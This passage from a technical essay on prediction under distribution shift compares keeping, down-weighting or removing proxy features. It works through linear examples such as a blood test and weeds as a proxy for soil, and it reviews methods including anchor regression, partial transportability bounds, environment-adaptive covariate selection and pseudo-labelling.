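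The complaint was therefore justified against the coarse diagram, and the remedy was to add knowledge to the diagram. The same holds for predictions. A square on cancer rules out every feature set in the aspirin example, but an analyst who knows that only the cancer rate has changed can put in the new rate and still make predictions. When the test rejects a proxy, it is worth checking whether the mechanism marked by the square can be divided into a part that changes and a part that does not.

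The last difficulty is that a square allows a change of any size. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, which may be what an engineer wants for a safety-critical system with an unknown destination. But hardly any mechanism is exactly the same in two places, so an analyst who draws a square for every conceivable difference will end up with squares everywhere and no usable features, although most of the differences may be tiny. A hospital that has changed its policy slightly has the same selection diagram as one that has reversed it. Suppose a hospital gives aspirin to 55% of its cancer patients and 22% of the others, instead of the 60% and 20% at the training hospital. With the numbers used above, the ordinary model's error there is 0.074, still lower than the surgery estimator's 0.079.

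## How large a change a proxy can survive

Whether a model can safely keep using a proxy depends on how much the proxy's relationship with the outcome might change. A selection diagram does not show this. The best-known argument for predicting from causes alone assumes that the relationship could change by any amount.

### The argument for causes alone

The argument rests on a theorem by Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. The theorem assumes a set of features that is stable in every environment, including the one where the model will be used, and allows everything else to differ by any amount. No predictor then has a lower worst-case squared error than the average outcome given the features in the set. The outcome's causal parents form such a set if the data include all of them and nothing alters the outcome's mechanism, and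 in that case the average is the causal-only predictor.

Suppose the causal-only predictor misses the outcome by random noise of the same size in every environment. One of the permitted environments turns the proxy into pure noise, unrelated to the outcome or its causes. In that environment, any predictor that also uses the proxy can at best match the causal-only one, so its worst-case error is at least as high.

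Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot show whether the set will stay stable in deployment. They also doubt that anyone can say much about an unseen environment without an assumption of this kind. The requirement that the data include every parent often fails too, and Zuo and Wang (2026) point out in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that the remaining parents may then be unstable. Using every stable feature is also not always best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a counterexample and a condition on the causal diagram under which the full stable set does have the lowest worst-case error.

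A predictor that uses only causal features can also have a lower average error in new environments than one trained in the ordinary way on pooled data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a proxy that depends on the outcome with a strength drawn at random for each environment. If the strengths average zero, the causal-only predictor has the lower average error. If the proxy usually varies with the outcome in the same direction, the causal-only predictor does better on average only when the strengths vary enough.

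### A worked example

How much variation is "enough" depends on the numbers. Let C be the outcome's only causal parent, and let X be an effect of the outcome:

Y = C + εY

X = Y + εX + v

C, εY and εX are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift v is zero in training but may be nonzero in deployment. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, C the patient's exposure to its cause, and X a blood test that reads too high at a new laboratory.

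The causal-only predictor is C. It misses the outcome by εY, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever happens to the blood test.

The blood test helps because, in training, X − C equals εY + εX, which is a noisy reading of the part of the outcome that C leaves out. The two noise terms have the same variance, so least squares attributes half of the difference to each, and the all-features predictor is C + 0.5(X − C). It misses the outcome by 0.5εY − 0.5εX − 0.5v, which gives a mean squared error of

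0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25v² = 0.5 + 0.25v²

The proxy halves the error in training. In deployment, it is harmless until v² reaches 2, a shift of about 1.4 in either direction, which is large given that the test's noise has a standard deviation of 1.

So far the choice has been between relying fully on the proxy and removing it, but a predictor can also use it less. Let the prediction be C + w(X − C), where w is the weight on the proxy. The mean squared error is then

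(1 − w)² + w²(1 + v²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w(2 + v²) = 1, so the best weight is

w = 1/(2 + v²)

and the error at that weight is 1 − w. At v² = 2, where full reliance and removal both have an error of 1, the best weight is 0.25 and the error is 0.75.

| v² | Error with the proxy removed (w = 0) | Error at w = 0.25 | Error at full reliance (w = 0.5) | Best weight | Error at best weight |
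|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

As v² grows, the best weight falls towards zero and the error rises towards 1. Removing the proxy is therefore the limiting case as the shift grows without bound, which agrees with the theorem. For any finite shift, some positive weight gives a lower error than removal.

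In practice nobody knows v exactly, but the formula uses only its size, not its sign. If v² can be anything up to a limit B², the weight 1/(2 + B²) gives the lowest worst-case error, because at any weight the error is highest when v² = B². If v varies from place to place around zero, the average of v² replaces v² in the formula, which then minimises the average error.

Reducing the weight works here because the prediction is a number that can change slightly. It helps less with a yes-or-no decision based on a few crude signals. In Li's two-signal model, once the shortcut's weight is below that of the invariant signal, reducing it further changes no decisions.

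When there are several proxies, the shift also determines which of them to keep. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) considers an outcome with several effects that can shift separately. Any group of these effects becomes the best set of features to use if the group doesn't shift and the averages of all the other effects shift far enough. So no single set of features is best under every shift.

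### Anchor regression

One way to estimate the size of future shifts is to look at how much the training environments differ from each other. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, built a method on this idea. An anchor is a variable that affects the system from outside, such as the hospital or the batch that a record came from. The method needs it only during training. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

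E[((Id − P)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P(Y − Xᵀb))²]

X is all the features together, and Y − Xᵀb is the prediction error. P keeps the part of the error that the anchor can account for, and Id − P keeps the rest. If the anchor is the hospital, P replaces each patient's error with the average error at that patient's hospital. The first term then measures how much errors vary within each hospital, and the second measures how large the hospitals' average errors are.

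The parameter γ sets how heavily the method penalizes errors that affect a whole hospital. At γ = 1, these errors count as much as errors within a hospital, and the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0, the method ignores differences between hospitals. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

Suppose the training data in the worked example come from two hospitals of equal size, with v = 1 at one and v = −1 at the other. The error within hospitals is (1 − w)² + w², and the error between them is w². Anchor regression therefore minimises (1 − w)² + w² + γw², which gives w = 1/(2 + γ). This is the earlier formula with γ in place of v². Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) gives the blood test a weight of 1/3 rather than 1/2, because the blood test already shifts between hospitals in the training data. The weight is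 0.25 at γ = 2 and approaches zero as γ grows.

The match is no accident. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the quantity that anchor regression minimises is exactly the worst-case mean squared error over a particular set of shifts:

{v such that vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}

Here v is the vector of shifts in all the variables, A is the anchor, and M is how strongly the anchor moves each variable. The symbol ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The set contains shifts in the directions in which the training environments already differed, up to √γ times the typical difference. With γ = 5, the guarantee at the new hospital would cover shifts in the blood test of up to 2.24.

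Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an example in which the causal effect is known. Each unit of X adds one unit to Y, and a hidden variable H affects both. The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares gives about 1.66 because X also carries information about H. Under their equations, the causal coefficient has a mean squared error of 5 however far X shifts. Least squares starts at 3.2 with no shift and passes 5 when the shift exceeds 2. Anchor regression with γ = 5 starts at 4.0 and stays below 5 until the shift reaches about 3.5, so the causal coefficient is the best of the three only for shifts larger than that. When they shifted the hidden variable instead of X, in a similar model, the causal coefficient did worse than the alternatives at every size of shift.

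Anchor regression requires a recorded anchor and assumes linear mechanisms with shifts that add to the variables. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both requirements for linear predictors. Its method compares the average squares and products of all the variables in two training environments. It then protects against any new environment where these averages exceed the two environments' mean by no more than γ/2 times an adjusted difference between them. The adjustment counts every difference as a possible increase, whichever environment had the larger value. At γ = 0 the method is least squares on the pooled data, and as γ grows it approaches a solution that depends only on how the two environments differ. That solution has a causal interpretation only under extra conditions, but the error guarantee holds without them.

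### Bounding the error from a diagram

Sometimes there is no basis for a numerical limit on the size of the change, as when a hospital replaces its prescribing policy with a completely different one. Even then, the mechanisms that stay the same restrict how much damage the change can do. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) turns this into a method for calculating the highest error a given classifier could have in a new environment.

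The analyst supplies data from one or more source environments and a selection diagram. The method then considers sets of causal models, with one model for each source environment and one for the new environment. It includes every set in which the source models reproduce the source data and any two environments share every mechanism that the diagram doesn't mark as different between them. The method searches these sets for the highest error the classifier could have in the new environment and uses that error as the bound.

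When every variable has a limited number of values, a finite description covers all of the infinitely many possible causal models. If Y and its only parent are binary, for instance, Y can respond to the parent in just four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as the parent, or the opposite. Any mechanism amounts to a set of probabilities for these responses, so the search only has to adjust those probabilities. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and use the same network wherever environments share a mechanism. They prove that, with enough data and a search that finds the true maximum, the bound is tight, meaning some permitted environment reaches it.

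One example has ten binary causes, an unstable feature W, and an effect Z of the outcome. Z copies the outcome 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. A classifier that uses only the causes errs 20% of the time in every environment. A classifier that uses the causes and W errs 1% and 4% of the time in the two source environments, but 49% of the time in a new one. The search found another environment where it errs 90% of the time. A classifier that outputs Z errs between 3% and 5% of the time in the two source environments and the new one.

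Z is not a cause of the outcome, but it predicts the outcome better than the causes do, even in the worst case. This does not contradict the theorem about causal-only predictors, which assumes that the mechanism behind Z can change without limit. Here the diagram has no square on Z, so that mechanism is fixed, and W can cause errors only in the 10% of cases where Z copies it. The search put Z's worst-case error at about 5%. The equations seem to permit the full 10% if the ten causes also shift to extreme values, so the search may have missed the maximum, but both figures are well below 20%.

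The same search can be used to train a classifier, through a loop called causal robust optimisation:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Find the permitted environment where its error is highest, and generate data from that environment.
3. Add the data to a growing collection, and retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error across the collection.
4. Repeat until the search can no longer find an environment that is noticeably worse than those already in the collection.

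With enough data and a perfect search, the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case error that the diagram and the source data allow.

### Colored MNIST

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested the loop on Colored MNIST, a standard benchmark for shortcuts. The classifier must decide whether a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, is five or higher. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source environment and 80% in the other. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape is wrong about 25% of the time. The diagram has a square on colour, which means that colour's link to the label could even reverse.

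In the worst permitted environment, classifiers from ordinary training had an error of about 95%. The error was 90% with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest error among the source environments, and 65% with invariant risk minimisation. All three did worse than guessing. These errors are higher than in most tests on this benchmark because the search builds the worst environment for each classifier, whereas the usual test uses a single held-out environment.

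The loop needed only three rounds. Starting from a random classifier, the search produced an environment where green almost always meant "five or higher". The next classifier learned to rely on colour, so the search reversed the colours and drove its error close to 100%. Colour was no help to a classifier trained on both environments, so it had to use the shapes. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible.

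Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven, because their method received the diagram and the others did not. The diagram gives away most of the answer by identifying colour as what may change. It also allows colour to change by any amount, so the loop ends by removing colour completely. If colour were guaranteed to agree with the label at least 75% of the time everywhere, a classifier that followed colour alone would be harmless, and removing colour would add 15 percentage points of error wherever the agreement was 90%.

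### Splitting a prediction in two

For most images and texts, nobody can draw a diagram with a node for each thing that might change. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, adapt the loop to such data by working with the internal representation of a neural network. They begin by splitting a prediction into two parts:

P(y | x) = Σ P(u | x) P(y | x, u), summed over the values of u

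Their example is a panel of people who answer moral questions. The input x is a question, y is the answer, and u is the respondent's unrecorded moral outlook. P(u | x) is the abduction part, an inference about what sort of person chose to answer this question. P(y | x, u) is the deduction part, the answer such a person would give. If the panel's members change, the old inferences about who is answering will be wrong, but a given sort of person will still answer a given question the same way.

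The training data determine only the sum, and many pairs of abduction and deduction parts add up to it. Each pair implies a different prediction for a new panel. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim search through these possibilities with what they call a representation transplant, a linear operation that replaces the abduction part of the representation and keeps the deduction part. They look for the transplant that most worsens the classifier's performance, and the loop proceeds as before.

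In the hardest version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training set and 80% in the other, but contradicts it in 90% of test images. Ordinary training and 13 other methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5%, while the transplant method scored 76.0%, about as well as shape alone allows. Its advantage was smaller or absent on more realistic images. On PACS, which covers photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 84.6%, slightly below the 85.5% of ordinary training. On OfficeHome, which covers everyday objects, it averaged 69.3%, the highest of the 15 methods, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that changes of style in PACS also affect the deduction part, which their method assumes is fixed.

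Protecting a classifier against too many shifts can leave it with nothing reliable to use. On the hardest version of Colored MNIST, the error stayed near 23% when the transplant could change up to 113 of the representation's 128 dimensions. When it could change all 128, the error rose to about 90%, because too little of the representation remained fixed to support a prediction.

The most important assumption behind the method's worst-case guarantee is that transplants of the source data match the inputs that will occur in the new environment. Nobody can check this before seeing data from that environment. If the match is only approximate, the lowest achievable worst-case error rises by at most an amount proportional to the mismatch, under some further technical conditions.

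### Choosing the limit, and guessing too low

All of these methods need some limit on what can change. The most convenient way to set one is to use the variation between training environments, but an analyst still has to decide how much larger a future shift could be. Berarducci and colleagues choose their multiplier by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to test each candidate value. This shows which value suits the environments already observed, but a new environment may differ more.

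Knowledge of the subject can directly supply a limit. A manufacturer may guarantee that a blood test is accurate to within a certain amount, and a regulation may restrict how far a hospital can depart from the usual treatment. A fixed mechanism can also limit the damage, as with the feature that copies the outcome 90% of the time. Unlabelled data from the new site can also help. In the worked example, the average of X − C at that site equals v, provided C still determines the outcome in the same way.

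In the worked example, the guess about v² can also be somewhat too low without making the proxy harmful. With the weight 1/(2 + B²), the proxy remains harmless until v² reaches 2 + 2B². An analyst who expects v² to be at most 2 uses a weight of 0.25, and the proxy does no harm until v² reaches 6. At v² = 10, the error is 1.25, which is higher than with the proxy removed but much lower than the 3.00 of full reliance.

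When the limit is uncertain, it is safer to set it too high than too low. An analyst who prepares for v² = 10 when there is no shift has an error of about 0.85, compared with 0.50 at the best weight and 1.00 with the proxy removed. An overestimate can lose most of the proxy's benefit but never makes the proxy harmful, whereas the loss from an underestimate has no upper bound.

An application with a fixed error limit may not have that freedom. If the limit is 0.9, removing the proxy pushes the error above it, and the best weight keeps the error within it only while v² is at most 8.

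Anchor regression can also underestimate a shift in a way that no choice of γ will fix. If all the training hospitals send their blood samples to the same laboratory, the test never shifts in the training data, so the penalty on its weight is zero and the weight stays at 0.5 however large γ is. Someone who knows that the new hospital uses a different laboratory then has to supply the limit.

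## Proxies for causes that were not measured

In the example of the blood test, the outcome had one causal parent and the data included it, so the causal-only predictor had the same error everywhere. Most datasets leave out some of the causes, and Zuo and Wang show how the guarantee then fails. Let C be the observed causal parents of the outcome Y, and let U be the unobserved ones. In environment e,

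Pₑ(Y | C) = Σ P(Y | C, U) Pₑ(U | C), summed over the values of U

The factor P(Y | C, U) is the outcome's mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The factor Pₑ(U | C) is the distribution of the hidden causes among cases with the same observed causes. It can vary between environments, and the left side then varies too.

Suppose that after a wet spring, a field yields well with probability 0.9 if its soil is rich and 0.4 if its soil is poor. The dataset includes rainfall but not soil quality. In a region where 80% of fields have rich soil, a field with a wet spring yields well 80% of the time. In a region where only 20% do, it yields well 50% of the time. Crops grow in the same way in both regions, but if a predictor based on rainfall, the only observed cause, is right in one region, it will be badly wrong in the other.

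A selection diagram for this case has a square on soil, and soil is the only variable that could block the path from the square to yield. No set of recorded features passes the stability test, so the theorem in favour of predicting from causes alone does not apply.

### A weed that reveals the soil

Zuo and Wang study the problem in a small linear model:

Y = C1 + C2 + εY

X = C1 − C2 + εX

In the farming example, let Y be the yield, C1 the richness of the soil and C2 the rainfall. X could be the density of a weed that grows in the strip around the field, thrives in rich soil and grows poorly in wet conditions. C1 is hidden, and C2 and X are observed. The weed doesn't affect the crop, so it is a spurious feature, but it is a proxy for the richness of the soil. C1, C2, εY and εX are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data.

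The causal-only predictor is C2. It misses the yield by C1 + εY, so its mean squared error is 2.

The weed helps because X + C2 equals C1 + εX, a noisy measurement of the soil. Because the soil and the noise have the same variance, least squares gives this measurement a weight of 0.5. The all-features predictor is therefore C2 + 0.5(X + C2), or 1.5C2 + 0.5X. It misses the yield by 0.5C1 − 0.5εX + εY, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

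Zuo and Wang derive a formula for the benefit of the proxy in a new environment. Let β be the coefficient of X in the trained predictor, which is 1/2 here, and let μ and μ0 be the average of C1 in the new environment and in training. As long as the variance of C1 stays at 1, the error without X minus the error with X is

2β − β²(Var(X) − Var(C2)) + β(2 − β)(μ − μ0)²

The proxy is worth keeping when this is positive. Three kinds of shift affect it differently:

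- If some farmers start to mow the strips, the weed's density varies for reasons unrelated to soil or rain. Extra noise of variance w on X raises Var(X) by w, and the benefit falls to 0.5 − 0.25w. The weed stops helping once w exceeds 2.
- If rainfall becomes more variable, Var(X) and Var(C2) rise by the same amount, and the benefit does not change.
- If the soil is richer on average by δ, the benefit rises to 0.5 + 0.75δ². Both predictors get worse, but the causal-only one gets worse faster. At δ = 2 its error is 6, compared with 2.5 for the predictor that uses the weed.

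A predictor can also give the weed a weight other than one half. Under mowing, the best weight on the reading X + C2 is 1/(2 + w), the same formula as for the blood test. Under a shift in the soil, the best weight is (1 + δ²)/(2 + δ²), which is 5/6 at δ = 2. The advice to rely less on a proxy when larger shifts are likely therefore holds for shifts in the proxy itself. When the hidden cause shifts, a predictor with fixed coefficients should give the proxy more weight.

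Methods that look for invariance do badly when average soil richness differs between the training regions. No feature set then has the same relation to yield in all of them, so a method that requires one predicts the average yield for every field. In every environment of the model, this is worse than predicting from rainfall.

Including the weed makes the prediction more stable, but not fully stable. Given rainfall alone, the expected yield is C2 + μ, which changes one for one with μ, the average soil. Given rainfall and the weed, it is (3C2 + X + μ)/2, which depends on μ only half as much. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that this kind of improvement is common when a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data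 fits a falling line because the hidden variable moves whole environments up or down. Adding summaries of each environment's features, such as their mean and spread, restored the rising line. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further.

The paper's evidence that hidden causes shift in real data is weaker. In seven of eight datasets, the paper estimates that knowing the environment adds about 2 units of information about a yes-or-no outcome beyond what the features provide. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit, so those estimates cannot be accurate.

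### Choosing features for each environment

Since the best feature set depends on the shift, Zuo and Wang propose choosing it separately for each environment. They call the method environment-adaptive covariate selection ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). It works as follows:

1. Build a library of predictors. For each candidate set of features, fit one predictor to the pooled training data and then leave it fixed.
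2. Summarise the features in each training environment without using the outcome. In the farming example, the summary could be the standard deviations of rainfall and weed density and the correlation between them.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in the library in every training environment.
4. Train a gate, a small model such as a decision tree that takes a summary and picks a predictor. Choose the gate with the lowest average error across the training environments.
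5. In a new environment, compute the same summary from unlabelled data, and use whichever predictor the gate picks for every case there.

Some versions average the predictors in the library instead of picking one. Analysts don't need to know which features are causes, but those who do can force every candidate set to include them.

The gate has to learn from examples of failure. In simulations of the model above, with test environments that covered all three kinds of shift, the gate had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. When none of the training environments contained a shift, its error was 2.42, the same as for always using the proxy. With only five training environments per kind of shift and very noisy outcomes, the gate was often wrong, and its error was 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always using the proxy.

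A more flexible alternative, which Zuo and Wang call a contextual predictor, lets every coefficient change with the summary. In the same simulations its error was 1.81, lower than the gate's, because it could reduce its reliance on the proxy gradually. But it has more to learn, and with eight irrelevant features added, its error was 3.02 and the gate's was 2.15. When it had seen no shifts in training, its error was 3.45.

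Zuo and Wang also tried both methods on real data. One task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The other was to predict the logarithm of income from 1.66 million American census records, treating each state as an environment.

| Method | Mean squared error, bicycle rentals | Mean squared error, census income |
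|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not tested |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bicycle data, as in the farming example, invariant causal prediction rejected every feature set and predicted the average. Compared with least squares, choosing features by day reduced the error by about 4%, and letting the coefficients vary reduced it by 13%. The summary describes a whole day's weather, so a morning prediction would have to rely on a forecast for the afternoon.

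On the census data, the gain from adaptive selection was 0.4%, far smaller than the variation between groups of held-out states. The contextual predictor's result also depended on a summary learned by a neural network. With a fixed summary of averages and proportions, its error rose to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, whose population is unlike that of any state in the training data. Its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for least squares. In an unfamiliar environment, a gate can at worst pick the wrong predictor from its library, but a contextual predictor may extrapolate to coefficients that make no sense in any environment.

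### Shifts that unlabelled data cannot tell apart

Suppose the variance of the weed's density is higher by w in a new region than it was in training, either because the soil varies more from farm to farm or because some farmers mow the strips. In both cases, the variance of X is 3 + w, the variance of C2 is 1 and their covariance is −1. All the variables are normally distributed with mean 0, so the two explanations produce exactly the same joint distribution of rainfall and weeds.

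They call for opposite decisions. The table gives the errors of the predictors trained earlier.

| Extra variance w | Rainfall only, if the soil varies more | Rainfall only, if farmers mow | Rainfall and weed, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The weed becomes more useful if the soil varies more, but if farmers mow, it does harm once w exceeds 2. No rule based on unlabelled data can make the right choice in both cases, regardless of its complexity or the amount of data. Averages have the same problem, because richer soil and a good year for weeds can raise the average density by the same amount. Zuo and Wang confirmed in simulations that their gate's error then falls between those of the two fixed predictors.

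To tell which explanation is true, an analyst would have to use labels from the new region to compare the errors of the all-features and rainfall-only predictors on the same fields. Monitoring only the error of the deployed all-features predictor would not be enough, because it is the same under both explanations.

Without labels, the decision depends on how likely each explanation is. At w = 6, keeping the weed when farmers mow adds 1 unit of error, and dropping it when the soil varies more adds 5. Keeping it therefore gives the lower expected error if the chance that the soil is responsible is more than one in six. This threshold rises with w, but never above one in four. The figures are specific to this model, but the asymmetry is more general. Extra noise in a proxy raises the squared error by the noise's variance times the square of the proxy's weight (here a quarter), while extra variation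 in a hidden cause that nobody accounts for adds its full variance.

### Assuming that only the hidden cause shifts

Proxy-based domain adaptation methods resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the hidden variable may become more or less common, but everything that depends on it, including the proxy, keeps the same relation to it. In the farm example, this assumption rules out mowing and good years for weeds.

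If, as assumed, only the soil can shift, the average of X + C2 in the new region equals the new average soil richness μ. Putting that value into (3C2 + X + μ)/2 gives predictions with an error of 1.5, however large the shift is. But if the weed is denser by δ for some other reason, the same correction pushes every prediction further in the wrong direction, and the error is 1.5 + δ². At δ = 2, the error is 5.5, compared with 2.5 for the uncorrected predictor and 2 for rainfall alone.

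Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, developed the idea for hidden subgroups of patients. A model trained at one hospital is to work at another where the same subgroups exist in different proportions. If p refers to the old hospital and q to the new one, the right prediction for a patient with features X is

q(Y | X) ∝ Σ p(Y | X, U) p(U | X) q(U)/p(U), summed over the subgroups U

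The symbol ∝ means that the results for the possible values of Y must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a subgroup makes up 10% of patients at the old hospital and 90% at the new one. Among patients with certain symptoms, 80% of those in the subgroup and 10% of the others have the disease. At the old hospital, 20% of the patients with these symptoms belong to the subgroup, so the probability of disease is 24%. At the new one, the formula multiplies the subgroup's share by 9 and the others' share by 1/9, and the probability becomes 77%.

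Nobody has recorded the subgroups, so the method infers them from two extra variables in the old hospital's data. One is a proxy, such as the region where a patient lives, which may stand in for income. The other is a "concept", such as a doctor's summary of the case, through which the raw features relate to the diagnosis. Within a subgroup, the proxy must be independent of all the other variables, so any association it has with them must come from the subgroups. If the proxy and the features take enough distinct values, these associations determine what the subgroups are like. The new hospital needs to supply only unlabelled features, from which the method estimates the proportion of patients in each subgroup there.

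In a simulation where a subgroup grew from 10% to 90%, the unadapted model's score fell from 0.96 to 0.69. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adaptation raised the score to 0.81, and a version that knew the subgroups reached 0.92. Another version of the method did worse than no adaptation when the proxy was very noisy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that analysts usually cannot test the assumptions, because the assumptions concern an unobserved variable.

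*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) estimates a bridge function instead of reconstructing the hidden variable. A bridge function is a function of the observed variables that has the same average as the outcome at every level of the hidden cause. On the farms, X + 2C2 is a bridge function because, among fields with a given soil and rainfall, both it and the yield average C1 + C2. An analyst can therefore learn the bridge function where yields are known and average it where they are not, without estimating the soil. This requires recording the proxy as well as the features in the new environment.

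Tsai and colleagues' method also requires either a concept recorded in both places or labelled data from several training environments. Without the concept, there must be at least as many environments as the hidden variable has categories. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number guarantees the right answer. They construct a case in which a wrong bridge fits every training environment perfectly and fails in a new one. They expect the error to shrink with more environments, provided the relationships are smooth, and in their simulations the method still helped with two environments.

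Anchor regression gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only bounded shifts, and it requires a record of the variable that drives the shift. Oberst and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, show that a single noisy proxy for that variable also gives protection, but against a smaller set of shifts. The size of that set depends on how noisy the proxy is, which cannot be determined from the data.

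### Using stable features to relabel the others

When a stable feature exists, it can help a model learn how to use the unstable ones in a new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) presents a way to do this without labels from that environment.

Colored MNIST illustrates the method. A digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour may be strongly linked to the label in a new environment, but the direction of that link is unknown. Suppose only 10% of the green digits there are five or higher.

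1. Label every new image by its shape. These guesses are called pseudo-labels, and a quarter of them are wrong.
2. Count how often each colour occurs with each pseudo-label. Among the green digits, 30% get the pseudo-label "five or higher": three quarters of the 10% that are, and a quarter of the 90% that are not.
3. Correct for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels. If p is the true share, then 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.30, so p = 0.10.
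4. Combine the evidence. For a green digit shaped like a five or higher, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of that label and colour gives odds of 1 to 9. The two labels are equally common, so the combined odds are 3 to 9, and the classifier answers "below five".

The classifier now relies on colour in the direction that is right for this environment, and is correct 90% of the time. It does better than the shape-only predictor that taught it. The general form of step 3 is

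P(Y = 1 | XU) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | XU) + ε0 − 1) / (ε0 + ε1 − 1)

XU is the unstable feature, Ŷ is the pseudo-label, and ε0 and ε1 are the shares of correct pseudo-labels among cases whose true labels are 0 and 1. The algorithm estimates these shares from the stable predictor's probabilities, so those probabilities must be accurate. It also uses the probabilities as pseudo-labels, instead of labels of 0 or 1. The stable predictor can be barely better than chance, though a weaker one requires more unlabelled data.

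The method depends on the stable and unstable features being independent given the label. In step 2, shape has to be misleading equally often for green and red digits. Eastwood and colleagues use two coins to show why some such condition is necessary. The stable feature is whether the first coin shows heads, and the unstable feature is whether the second does. In one environment, the label is "yes" when both coins show heads. In another, it is "yes" when the first shows heads and the second shows tails. The coin flips alone look the same in both environments, and the first coin predicts the label equally well, but heads on the second coin makes "yes" more likely in one environment and less likely in the other. Pseudo-labels based on the first coin are not enough to determine which of these effects the second coin has.

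On the hardest version of Colored MNIST, the method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for its stable predictor alone and 89.9% for a model trained on labelled data from the test environment. Representation transplants discard colour to guard against a reversal in its relationship to the label, and they did only about as well as shape alone allows. With pseudo-labels, a model can instead learn how colour relates to the label in the test environment. The method also reached 88.6% on artificial data that violated the independence condition, perhaps because the violation was mild in the test environment.

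The gains were smaller on realistic data. On PACS, adaptation added between two and three percentage points in each of the four picture styles. On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images, it gave no clear advantage over ordinary training once all the methods were properly tuned.

In the farm example, this approach fails when the average soil differs between regions. No recorded feature is then stable, so none can be used to make reliable pseudo-labels.

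### Building steadier features out of proxies

In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) consider a setting with no stable features, where only proxies for the outcome's causes and direct effects are measured. They look for a feature set that reduces what they call context sensitivity, I(Y : M | X), rather than requiring a stable set. Context sensitivity measures how much information the shifting mechanisms M still provide about the outcome Y once the features X are known, and it is zero for a stable set.

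The proxies fall into three groups. A good proxy carries information about a hidden variable that lies between a shifting mechanism and the outcome, as soil does. Adding the proxy partly blocks the path from the mechanism to the outcome, which reduces context sensitivity even though the proxy itself is not stable. A bad proxy carries information about a hidden effect of the outcome that some outside change also affects. That hidden variable is a collider, so using a proxy for it opens a path between the outside change and the outcome. An ambiguous proxy carries both kinds of information.

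An analyst who can classify a few proxies from background knowledge can use the data to classify others. If two proxies are still correlated among cases with the same outcome, they must either share an unmeasured cause or both reflect causes of the outcome. A proxy correlated in this way with a good proxy therefore contains some good information, and likewise for bad proxies and bad information. A proxy correlated in this way with both kinds is ambiguous.

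Mazaheri and colleagues handle an ambiguous proxy by training an auxiliary model to predict a good proxy from it, separately for each value of the outcome, and then replacing the ambiguous proxy with the model's predictions. Among cases with the same outcome, the good and bad hidden variables are independent, so information about the bad ones doesn't help predict the good proxy, and an ideal auxiliary model discards it. This guarantee requires that the good and bad parts of the ambiguous proxy can be separated in principle. It also assumes that shifts change the hidden variables but not how the proxies depend on them, so it doesn't cover mowing, which does change that dependence.

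They tested the method by predicting whether Americans earned more than $50,000, training on census data from 2019 and testing on data from 2021. Education was the good proxy. Commuting time and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, were ambiguous proxies because many people began working from home during the pandemic and the rules for staying enrolled in Medicaid changed. One auxiliary model predicted education from commuting time and Medicaid status among high earners, and another did the same among low earners. The final model used both predictions and education itself.

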